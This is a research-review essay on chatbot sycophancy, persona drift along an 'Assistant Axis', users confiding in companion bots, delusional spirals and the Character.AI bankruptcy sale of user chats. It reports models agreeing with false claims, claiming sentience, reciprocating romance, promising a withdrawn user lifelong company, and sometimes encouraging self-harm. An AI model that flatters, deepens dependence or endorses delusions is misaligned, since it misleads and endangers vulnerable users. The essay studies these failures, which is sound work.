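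The results also depended on who chose between the replies. When users made false claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena's voters may have picked what they liked, while Community Alignment was designed to study people's values. People confide about personal matters such as disputes with friends and partners, so a company that trains on votes like Chatbot Arena's has more reason to worry than the overall gap suggests.

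Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much sycophancy such gaps would produce. They point out that even sensible choices could make a model sycophantic. If most of the claims in the data are true, rewarding agreement is usually right, but the model may learn to agree whether or not a claim is true.

Developers can also have a language model judge the replies using a rubric, a short description of what a good reply does. In their second study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as empathy, courtesy and supportiveness. The request did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics reward it. The supportiveness rubric favors replies that "validate their views" and penalizes those that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewards replies that avoid contentious corrections even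 when the user has the facts wrong.

A rubric affects a model only once it has become a number. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, which wrote eight replies to each message. A larger model read each reply alongside the rubric and gave it a score from 1 to 5. The training program converted the score to a reward between 0 and 1, then compared it with the rewards of the other seven replies:

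reward = (score − 1) / 4

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a man insists that his sister stopped calling out of spite. Four replies agree with him and score 4, and four question his account and score 2, which gives rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. Subtracting the average reward (0.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (0.25) gives the agreeing replies an advantage of about +1 and the others about −1. Scores of 4 and 3 would have produced almost the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. A judge that favors agreement slightly but consistently can therefore push a model toward agreement about as strongly as a judge that favors it by a lot.

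For each value, the researchers also trained a model with a rubric that rewarded the opposite. The rubric opposing empathy, for example, rewarded putting accuracy ahead of making the user feel good. After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test cases, compared with 36.93% for models trained to suppress them. The 2.95-point difference is small, but it went in the same direction for all 20 values and was still growing, up from 1.07 points after 250 steps. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at nearly six points.

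Part of the difference came from the opposing rubrics, which explicitly asked for corrections. A model trained with a neutral rubric agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, so promoting the values accounts for about two of the 2.95 percentage points. The researchers also chose values that seemed likely to cause trouble. When they tested 20 randomly chosen values, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The experiment shows that a kindly worded rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not that companies' rubrics usually do.

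It also suggests a remedy, which is to score comfort and agreement separately. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, does this. One score measures whether the model endorsed a doubtful claim in something the user could send or act on. The other measures whether it responded to the feeling, fear or boundary the user had expressed, regardless of whether it agreed. A judge that used both scores in training could reward a reply that comforts the man and still asks whether his sister might have another reason.

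### How a conversation can shift a model's character

Training sets a model's weights before anyone confides in it, but the same weights can produce very different characters. A model trained on novels, forums and interviews can continue a text in the voice of a pirate or a tax adviser. Developers then train it to answer as one character, a helpful AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked inside three models that anyone can download and examine (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to see how firmly they keep to that character.

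As a model processes text, each layer calculates thousands of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat these as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and subtracting one point from another gives a direction. Lu and colleagues wanted to find the direction that separates the Assistant from other characters.

The researchers listed 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and wrote five instructions for playing each one. Under each instruction, the model answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. That gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model discarded the answers that didn't express the role well enough, and the researchers averaged the activations over the words of the remaining answers. This average, called a role vector, represents the model's activations when it plays that character. They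 did the same for the model's ordinary answers, which it gave with no instruction or with one like "Respond as yourself".

The Assistant Axis is the difference between these averages:

Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average of the role vectors

The researchers based this calculation only on roles the model had fully played. They also checked the result with a statistical method that finds the main way the role vectors differ. In all three models, that difference ran from characters like bards and ghosts to ones like reviewers and consultants, in nearly the same direction as the axis.

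Projecting a reply's activations onto the axis gives a number that is higher the more the model's internal state resembles that of the default Assistant. Moving the activations along the axis also changes the model's behavior. When the researchers told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo.

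### Why confiding moves the model and coding doesn't

Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users who wanted coding help, writing help, emotional support, or a discussion of AI and consciousness. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long, and measured the projection at every turn. The models stayed within the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing, but moved well away from it in the emotional and philosophical conversations. This happened in all three models, whichever AI played the user.

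The researchers then converted 15,000 of the users' messages into numerical summaries of their meaning and tested how well these predicted the model's position on the axis. The latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation kept models near the Assistant end. Messages that disclosed something painful, such as one about hands shaking during a pottery class, were among those that moved models away from it. So a model moves away from the Assistant end in a supportive conversation and stays near it in a coding session mainly because of the kind of messages the user keeps sending.

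It is less certain why painful disclosures have this effect. AI assistants typically handle practical requests, whereas in most human writing the person who hears a painful secret is a friend, lover or relative. A model that continues the text in a likely way could take on one of those roles. Lu and colleagues found some indirect support for this in models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Pushing these models toward the Assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists and consultants. The role of professional listener therefore seems close to the Assistant, which suggests that the role of intimate confidant, rather than counselor, draws the model away.

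In one test conversation, a simulated user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to tell anyone about. Qwen presented itself as "someone who will always listen without judgment". As the user became more isolated and talked of going off-grid, the model offered to walk with them there. When the user said they would never talk to anyone else again, it replied, "I will be with you forever", and did not suggest that they seek other company. It also missed a possible allusion to suicide. Its projection on the axis fell slowly throughout the conversation.

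The researchers then replayed the user's messages with activation capping, which stops the projection from falling below a chosen level. At each of the layers concerned, the method changes the activations as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the layer's activations, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection, and τ is the cap, which despite its name is the minimum projection allowed. If τ is 10 and the projection is 12, the smaller of 2 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the projection is 7, the smaller of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds three units of *v*, raising the projection to 10. Lu and colleagues set the cap at about the Assistant's average position and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers. With the best settings, the models lost no performance overall on tests of knowledge, math, following instructions and emotional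 intelligence.

With capping, Qwen still gave the isolated user emotional support but steered them toward other people. Capping had a similar effect on Llama in a conversation with a user who had grown attached to it. The capped model identified the user as being in serious distress, whereas without capping it endorsed their talk of leaving the world behind.

These cases show that the model's position on the axis affects how it treats a vulnerable user, since the messages were the same and only the activations differed. But they are only a few simulated conversations, and a real user might have answered the capped model differently. Lu and colleagues do not claim that the capped replies were the best possible.

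Movement along the axis can also accompany a change in behavior without causing it. *Social Priors* (2026), which studied how descriptions of AI users affect a model's trust and cooperation, used the axis that Lu and colleagues had released for Qwen. Its fine-tuned models had moved away from the Assistant, but capping that movement did not affect the behavior under study.

"Drift" may also suggest a more complete change than actually occurs. *Many Are My Names* (2026) broke the activations of Gemma and a small Llama model into smaller components, called features. It found that many of the Assistant's features stay active when the model plays a role but are mostly absent when it writes about a character in a story. This suggests that a model playing a devoted companion is still partly the Assistant.

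### Does it happen in newer models?

None of the three models Lu and colleagues examined was among the most capable of its time, and none did the step-by-step reasoning that many current models do before answering. Companies do not publish the weights of their leading models, so outsiders cannot measure the axis in them and can only check whether the models behave as though they drift.

In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI that were free to use in April 2026. An AI played four users, including a widowed retiree called Ray, in conversations of up to 12 turns. In some conversations, the user treated the model more and more like a person, grew attached to it and relied on it for decisions. In others, the same user did none of this. A second AI scored each reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the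 bond).

Six of the eight models encouraged the bond significantly more when the user escalated in all three ways. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. By the tenth turn, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was telling the widower, "You aren't just a session of data to me; you are Ray". Five models' scores rose during these conversations, while GPT-5's stayed roughly level.

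These results depended heavily on which model was the judge. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, also played the users and could have favored models from its own family. A judge from OpenAI ranked the eight models in almost the same order but found a significant increase in only four. The most encouraging model scored 7.1 times as high as the least encouraging when Claude was the judge, but 2.4 times as high with the OpenAI judge. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the differences.

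Singh and colleagues present their benchmark as an application of the research on drift, but the benchmark can't confirm the explanation. The simulated user's messages became more intense every turn, so a model that only matched the latest message would also seem to drift. The results do show that a recent model doesn't have to give way, and that models from the same company behave alike whatever their size. That suggests the behavior depends on how companies train their models.

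Practical work may not always keep a model in character. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) took long coding sessions that developers had donated, paused them at various points, and asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. Models that would normally say they have no preferences often named a favorite. For 17 of 23 models, replies were at least 0.3 points less assistant-like, on a scale from 0 to 3, after a real session than after meaningless filler of the same length.

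The coding conversations that Lu and colleagues ran lasted at most 15 turns, whereas the main session here had 1,242. But length may not explain the disagreement, because Ding and colleagues found the change already present at the earliest point they measured. They also judged the wording of replies rather than activations, and did not assume that any inner persona had changed. Stating a preference for Python is much less personal than promising to stay with someone forever, but keeping to practical subjects may not be enough to stop a model from sounding more like a person.

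### Do the explanations compete?

The explanations make different predictions. If warmth training is responsible, a warm chatbot should make more mistakes than a plain version of the same model from the first message, and even more if the user is sad. If the rubric is responsible, the damage should depend on the rubric's wording, and a model rewarded separately for comfort and for accuracy should be both comforting and accurate. If drift is responsible, the same model should change within a conversation as the subject becomes painful, and recover when the user asks for something practical. Drift can also explain behavior that has little to do with agreement, such as promising lifelong companionship.

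Some effects of confiding have a simpler explanation than these, which is that the user's earlier disclosures are still in the context and the model uses them. In the experiments by Kwok and colleagues, one model still mentioned a user's panic attacks after the user had moved on to practical questions. If a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest message, drift should have faded by then.

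The explanations are mostly compatible, since rewards and fine-tuning shape the model before release and drift happens afterward. A company could write a rubric that rewards empathy, get a warmer model, and then find that painful conversations pull it further from the Assistant. But a model can be warm without having drifted, since the traits closest to the default Assistant in Llama included "supportive", "patient" and "diplomatic".

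Research on the internal mechanisms of sycophancy also suggests several overlapping causes. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes earlier work in which pushing a model toward a doubting or scrutinizing character made it less sycophantic, even though the direction for that character was largely independent of the one for sycophancy. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a single direction that makes models give in when a user pushes back. Where such a direction existed, removing it eliminated only about a quarter of the behavior.

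The explanations do conflict over why warm models made the most extra errors when the user was sad. Warmth training may have changed the Assistant character itself, so that it now puts comfort first. Or it may have made the model more likely to slip out of that character when it reads a sad message. Researchers could test this by measuring the warm models' activations along the axis and capping them while the models answer sad users. If the extra errors disappeared, developers could protect those users without giving up the warmth. If the errors remained, capping would only be keeping the model in a character that already puts comfort first, and developers would have to change the training.

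## What happens to users when confiding and agreement reinforce each other?

People open up to a listener who accepts them, and a language model can become more accepting as its context fills with what they confide. If both effects are strong enough, they could reinforce each other. Several researchers suspect that this happens in long chatbot conversations and leaves some users more dependent, or convinced of things that aren't true.

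### The loop, step by step

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has stopped speaking to his brother over money. The chatbot replies that his anger makes sense. He feels understood, so he adds that his brother was always the favorite and that he has started drinking. When he then asks whether he should skip his brother's wedding, the model, with all of this in its context, criticizes him less than it would a stranger, and the next day he comes back and tells it more.

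Friendships form in much the same way in Reis and Shaver's model, and the process is usually good. The loop becomes harmful when acceptance turns into unwarranted agreement, and the man hears that he is right about his brother when he isn't.

Experiments support some of the links. Models often withhold criticism when the context includes a user's mood or profile, although the size of the effect varies greatly between models and some disclosures make a model more likely to challenge the user. Agreement also appears to bring people back. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) compared people who got advice about a conflict from a sycophantic model with people who got it from a less agreeable one. Those with the sycophantic model trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and said they were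 more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often.

On this evidence, the man in the example would trust the chatbot more and be less likely to call his brother. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do, and we would need separate evidence to show that people who want to use a chatbot again also confide more deeply in it.

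### Does feeling understood lead people to confide more?

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested the user's side of the loop over four weeks in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's activations to make it friendlier or subtracted to make it colder, and used it to create five versions of Llama 3.1 70B. The coldest was formal and distant, while the friendliest joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself.

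They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal and emotional topics or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats. The table shows how much two of these assignments changed participants' answers, on scales from 0 to 100.

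| | Friendlier versions compared with colder ones | Emotional topics compared with politics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with disclosing | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |

A friendlier model made people feel much better understood but only slightly more comfortable confiding in it. The topic affected their comfort more, and the gap between emotional topics and politics grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth. Over the same month, people's sense of being understood fell in every group by about 1.7 points a week, and the decline was faster with the friendlier versions.

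This does not fit the loop very well. If feeling understood led people to confide, comfort with disclosing should have fallen too, at least relative to the politics group. A more likely explanation is that people who discuss their feelings every weekday get used to it. The widening gap could also mean that the politics group became less comfortable. Kirk and colleagues asked how comfortable people were with disclosing, which may not match how much they disclosed.

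Access to earlier chats had little effect on most measures, although participants clearly noticed when the model remembered them. This also fits poorly with the idea that confiding and agreement reinforce each other, because memory should enrich the model's context from one day to the next. But the researchers didn't report whether memory made the model more agreeable, so this tests only whether being remembered makes people more attached.

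Attachment grew even as the pleasure faded. In the first session, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the advantage had shrunk to 4. People also became sadder when conversations ended, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access. When offered extra time to say goodbye, 44% took it. About 23% of participants showed signs of wanting the AI more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. There was roughly one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people who got a friendlier version instead of a colder one, and one for every 11 who had both a friendlier version and emotional topics.

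### What people's own conversations contain

To learn what happens when someone talks to a chatbot for hours, researchers have turned to conversations that users shared, because experiments with short daily sessions can't show this.

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that users of companion apps had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. Software extracted the text and scored each turn for eight emotions. The emotions in the chatbots' replies tended to follow those in the users' messages. When a user's joy score was one point higher, the chatbot's next turn scored 0.33 points higher for joy. The equivalent figures were 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger. Overall, the chatbots' replies scored higher than the users' messages for joy and optimism, and lower for anger.

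The researchers describe this as amplifying users' emotions, but the results are weaker than that. After a user's burst of emotion, the chatbot expressed more of that emotion than it usually did, but figures well below one suggest that it expressed less than the user had. Half of the conversations were no more than about five turns long, and people chose which ones to post, so they are likely to be unusually dramatic. The conversations show that companion chatbots responded to a user's mood, but they are too short to show a spiral.

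Much longer records come from people who say a chatbot harmed them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, obtained 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people, many of them members of a support group. One had died by suicide. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel or woken a conscious being inside the chatbot.

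After reading the logs, the team drew up 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as expressing isolation, claiming to be sentient or declaring romantic interest. A language model then applied the codes to every message, using the three messages before it as context. The researchers also labeled a sample of 560 messages themselves, and the model matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

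All 19 users in these logs expressed friendship toward the chatbot, and 15 expressed romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained something the researchers coded as sycophantic, but that figure includes summaries of what the user had just said, which a good counselor would also offer.

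Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues note that affection could be a cause or a result of long conversations, and their method can't tell these apart. It compared messages at the same relative point in a conversation, and a message halfway through a chat of 1,000 messages has 500 left, while one halfway through a chat of 100 has 50. The finding therefore mostly means that romantic messages occurred in long conversations, perhaps because people take a while to express romantic feelings.

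Without logs from people who had long, affectionate and harmless relationships with a chatbot, we can't tell whether affection is more common when things go wrong. The logs do show that some users worked to keep the relationship going by writing elaborate messages to paste into new chats, so that "their" chatbot would come back with the same personality. One user who had concluded that the chatbot might have lied still refused to leave it, writing that "a better and true friend wouldn't just turn their back after one fight".

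### Who influences whom?

A chatbot that echoes a delusion may not make it worse. People have long built delusions around radio and television, which could not agree with them, and some of these 19 users might have become just as deluded without a chatbot. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility using nearly the same set of messages.

A language model labeled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The researchers then assumed that every delusional message makes later ones more likely, and that this influence fades with each turn. For either party:

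log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + *β*₁*z*₁ + *β*₂*z*₂

Here *z*₁ is the remaining influence of the other party's delusional messages, and *z*₂ is the remaining influence of the speaker's own. The *β* values are the strengths of the two influences. Log-odds express probability on a scale where adding a fixed amount multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The table gives the half-life of each influence (the number of turns it takes to fade by half) and its average effect over all the conversations.

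| Influence | Half-life (turns) | Average added log-odds | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 | 1.09 | 3.0 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that faded quickly, while the chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. On average, the chatbot's influence on itself was the largest. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so.

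If that is right, a model may keep agreeing because it has already agreed, even if the user confides nothing new. The man who fell out with his brother could ask only practical questions from then on and still get answers that favored his side. Starting a new chat should then help, unless he pastes in the old one or a memory feature restores it.

Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of the model in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, and it fit the data significantly worse. They take this as evidence of a feedback loop, while stressing that it does not prove causation. With 390,447 messages, even a slight influence would be statistically significant. The labels are also a weakness, since most human raters disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. A chatbot's reply often restates what the user believes, so the software may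 detect a belief in the reply that it missed in the user's own message. The reply would then help predict the user's next message without having influenced it. Persistent topics could produce a similar pattern, since both parties will keep making strange claims while they discuss a strange theory.

Agreement can be dangerous even for users who aren't gullible. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Kartik Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who weighs evidence perfectly. A sycophantic chatbot could still lead this user into false confidence, even if it told them only true facts, by selecting those that supported what they already suspected.

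For example, suppose a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that her coworkers are plotting against her, or odds of 1 to 4. The chatbot points out four facts, such as a meeting she wasn't invited to, each twice as likely if there is a plot as if there isn't. If she treats them as a fair sample, each fact doubles the odds, which reach 4 to 1, or 80%. Every fact was true, but the chatbot left out evidence against a plot, such as her coworkers' invitations to lunch. Making models more accurate will therefore not be enough to prevent this problem. The simulation shows only that such a spiral is possible, not how often it happens to real people.

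### Companionship and well-being

Few users develop delusions, so the effects on ordinary users matter more for most people. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. About 12% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "partner".

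People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and more willing to disclose personal things to them. Companionship users had lower well-being than other users who spent as much time and effort on chatbots, and the gap was largest among those who disclosed the most. Greater willingness to disclose was associated with lower well-being for companionship users (0.08 − 0.38 = −0.30), but with very slightly higher well-being for everyone else (coefficient 0.08). This pattern appeared when the researchers identified companionship users by their stated main reason for using chatbots, but was not significant when they identified them by how they described the relationship.

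Unhappy people have more unhappiness to confide, which could explain why people who confide more in a companion report lower well-being. Of the conversations with high disclosure, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% suicidal thoughts. One user, whose unhappiness clearly began long before they used the chatbot, recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether it could be a "pretend parent". The well-being score also included questions about loneliness, support and belonging, so anyone who sought a companion because they were lonely would score lower almost by definition.

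However, people who used chatbots more intensively had higher well-being overall. The intensity scale covered time spent, pride in using chatbots, and whether people would be sorry to lose them. So some signs of attachment were associated with higher well-being, at least among people who weren't mainly looking for company.

The researchers also analyzed 464,687 messages from the 237 participants who donated their chats. According to a table in the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, these donors were more often single, disclosed more and had lower well-being than participants who kept their chats private. (The table also shows that intensive users were less likely to donate, although the supplement's text says the opposite.) Zhang and colleagues adjusted for who donated, but only by age, gender, relationship status and length of use. The donated chats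 therefore probably contain more confiding and more distress than most.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), Zhang calls AI companionship a "social snack" that satisfies people briefly without nourishing them. The article describes a possible vicious circle in which lonely people turn to chatbots, see others less and become lonelier. That may be true, but the study surveyed each person only once, so it can't show that anyone became lonelier.

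The experiment by Kirk and colleagues could measure change, and it found very little. After a month, people who had talked to the friendlier versions had the same emotional health as people who had talked to the colder ones, and their social health did not differ significantly. Discussing emotional topics left people slightly worse off than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. People who had only one session did about as well as those who discussed their feelings for a month, while the politics group did a little better. The researchers therefore suspect that the emotional conversations missed a possible benefit rather than caused direct harm. However, they did not randomly assign people to one session or a month, so this comparison is less reliable. An average effect near zero could also hide serious harm to a few people, and a month of short chats may be too little to isolate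 anyone from their friends.

### Relief

Chatbots can comfort people. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants felt 2.5 points better on a 100-point scale right after talking to a friendlier version than after talking to a colder one, though the benefit shrank over the month. One Character.AI user told Zhang and colleagues that chatbots had provided "an outlet where I don't feel anxious", and others said they felt less lonely. Such relief can be worth having even if it doesn't last.

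Chu and colleagues cite a survey of Replika users in which 3% credited the app with easing suicidal thoughts. That is a small share, but the app has reported tens of millions of users. The survey relied on users' own judgment of what had helped them, and it may have missed people who stopped using the app because it failed them.

The best evidence of lasting benefit comes from chatbots designed for treatment. Moore and colleagues describe Michael Heinz and colleagues' randomized trial of Therabot, a chatbot for adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Its users' symptoms improved significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, since almost any attention may help more than none, but many people who need therapy are waiting for it. The result also shows that confiding in a chatbot doesn't have to be harmful, and how the chatbot responds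 seems to matter more than the confiding itself.

A chatbot can also help by encouraging someone to seek support elsewhere, but it doesn't do so reliably. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of its responses to them, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%. The logs came from people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, so the failure rate for users in general is probably lower. Even a low rate would be alarming, and families have sued over several deaths.

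### Which comes first, the loneliness or the companion?

Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people in the study were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so might have made them lonelier over time. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a separate study, based partly on social media data, that found short-term comfort and possible long-term distress. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers on that study, emphasizes that the effects depend heavily on context.

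Following people for a year is much better than asking them once, but as with weekly surveys of closeness, what happens first may not cause what happens later. A slowly failing marriage could first lead someone to use a chatbot and later make them lonelier, even if the chatbot helped.

Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning lonely people to either a companion chatbot or another activity for the same half hour, such as a phone call with a volunteer, and tracking their loneliness and contact with friends for a year. If companion chatbots deepen loneliness, the chatbot group should first see less of their friends and then feel lonelier.

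Testing the loop itself would require a different experiment. Researchers could separately vary how readily a chatbot agrees with people and whether earlier confidences remain in its context. If the loop exists, people should confide more deeply each week when the chatbot both agrees readily and remembers, and reducing its agreement or removing its memory should slow this down. The researchers would need to read what people wrote as well as ask how they felt. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues collected both kinds of data in a four-week experiment, which recorded more than 300,000 messages from 981 people and measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

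It would be wrong to give vulnerable people a chatbot that agrees with everything they say. But many already use agreeable chatbots, so researchers could randomly give some of them one that agrees less and see whether they get better.

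## Who ends up holding what people confide?

Someone who tells a companion chatbot about a failing marriage is also telling the company that runs it. The relationship with the chatbot can feel like friendship, while the terms of the relationship with the company are in a privacy policy that the user may never have read. The chatbot can't gossip to the user's friends, but the company can store the conversation, train on it, lose it or sell it.

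Communication researchers call privacy between individuals horizontal and privacy between a person and an institution vertical. On social media the two are fairly easy to tell apart, because a friend reads the post and a company stores it. In a companion chat, the user shares things with both the character and the company through the same text box, and the character may make promises the company hasn't made. When two consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it wrote, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me", as Jones recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026).

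### How users manage both relationships

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed fifteen users of companion apps, aged 18 to 44, most of whom mainly used Replika. The users felt safe with the chatbot largely because it had no connection to anyone they knew. One said there was "no risk at all of someone like her telling somebody". Several worried more about the company losing their conversations, which they saw as the foundation of the relationship, than about it collecting too much.

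They were warier of the company. Some used false names or a separate email address, and others withheld photographs, full names or Social Security numbers. One participant would share any text, because they thought nobody could trace it to them, but was more careful about showing their face.

Users take all of these precautions before pressing send. After that, participants felt they had little control, and one assumed the company would keep a copy of anything they deleted. Some dealt with this by reading the privacy policy closely, some by trusting the company, and some by deciding their data didn't matter much. The chatbot's friendliness could also make participants less cautious, and one said it was easy to "overshare, especially by mistake".

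Chiu and Foote interviewed only fifteen people, too few to show how common these habits are, and recruited partly from a Replika forum, where users are probably fonder of their companions than most. But the participants were right about how little control they had. Some had at first felt more comfortable with smaller companies such as Replika and Character.AI than with large technology companies, though they also wondered how stable the smaller ones were. The interviews took place in early 2025, and by the end of 2026 Character.AI was selling its users' chats in bankruptcy.

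### Character.AI goes bankrupt

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts, often by selling assets. According to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026), chief executive Colin Adams blamed legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and investors' worries about litigation. The litigation included claims over the deaths of young users. Disney had offered $20 million to license some of the technology, but its deal left out users' data, so the chats would have to go to someone else.

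American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal information. If a company's privacy policy forbids giving that information to outsiders, the company can sell it only in a way that fits the policy or with a court's approval. Before the court can approve a sale, a consumer privacy ombudsman must be appointed as an independent expert to advise it on what the sale would mean for customers. The court must also find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

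The dispute therefore began with Character.AI's promise to users in its policy: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company argued that the policy already permitted the transfer. The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, asked for an ombudsman, as did 39 states and the District of Columbia. On October 30 the judge declined to require one but encouraged the company to consider it.

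The Trustee's office called the policy "ambiguous", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The company's reading has some merit, since selling a whole business differs from selling a customer list to a data broker. But the company chose the wording, and most users would take "we do not sell" to mean that nobody would ever pay for their conversations. The states did get their ombudsman. North Carolina's attorney general reported that the court ordered an appointment after all, and the Trustee named Lucy Thomson on November 18.

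### What the states objected to

In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats*, 2026). They counted more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some of the chats are with "therapist" and "physician" characters and concern self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. Each chat comes with the user's profile and IP address, along with risk scores for users the company had flagged.

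A false name gives little protection against a buyer who has all that. Even without the IP address, months of talk about someone's job, town and family could identify them.

The attorneys general also said that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data, and could resell the data. The states had set out nine conditions in October, but the company's draft contract included none of them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them.

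Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) described bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", in a remark reprinted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. The states argue that bankruptcy shouldn't release a company from these obligations, because privacy laws still apply to it. One federal law, for example, requires a company to get a parent's verified consent before passing on the personal details of a child under 13.

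Users also could not know who might end up with their chats. The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI selected it. The company tried to keep its backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the bid, as Harrison Dupré reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

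### The auction and its price

Smirks and Pangs won the auction at the start of December. News reports give several prices, mostly because they measure different things.

| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The opening bid in cash, before the buyer took on certain liabilities |
| $24.7 million | The cash in the winning bid |
| Over $32 million | The whole winning bid, including non-cash items |
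| $20 million | Disney's separate deal, which includes no chats |
| About $52 million | Both deals together |

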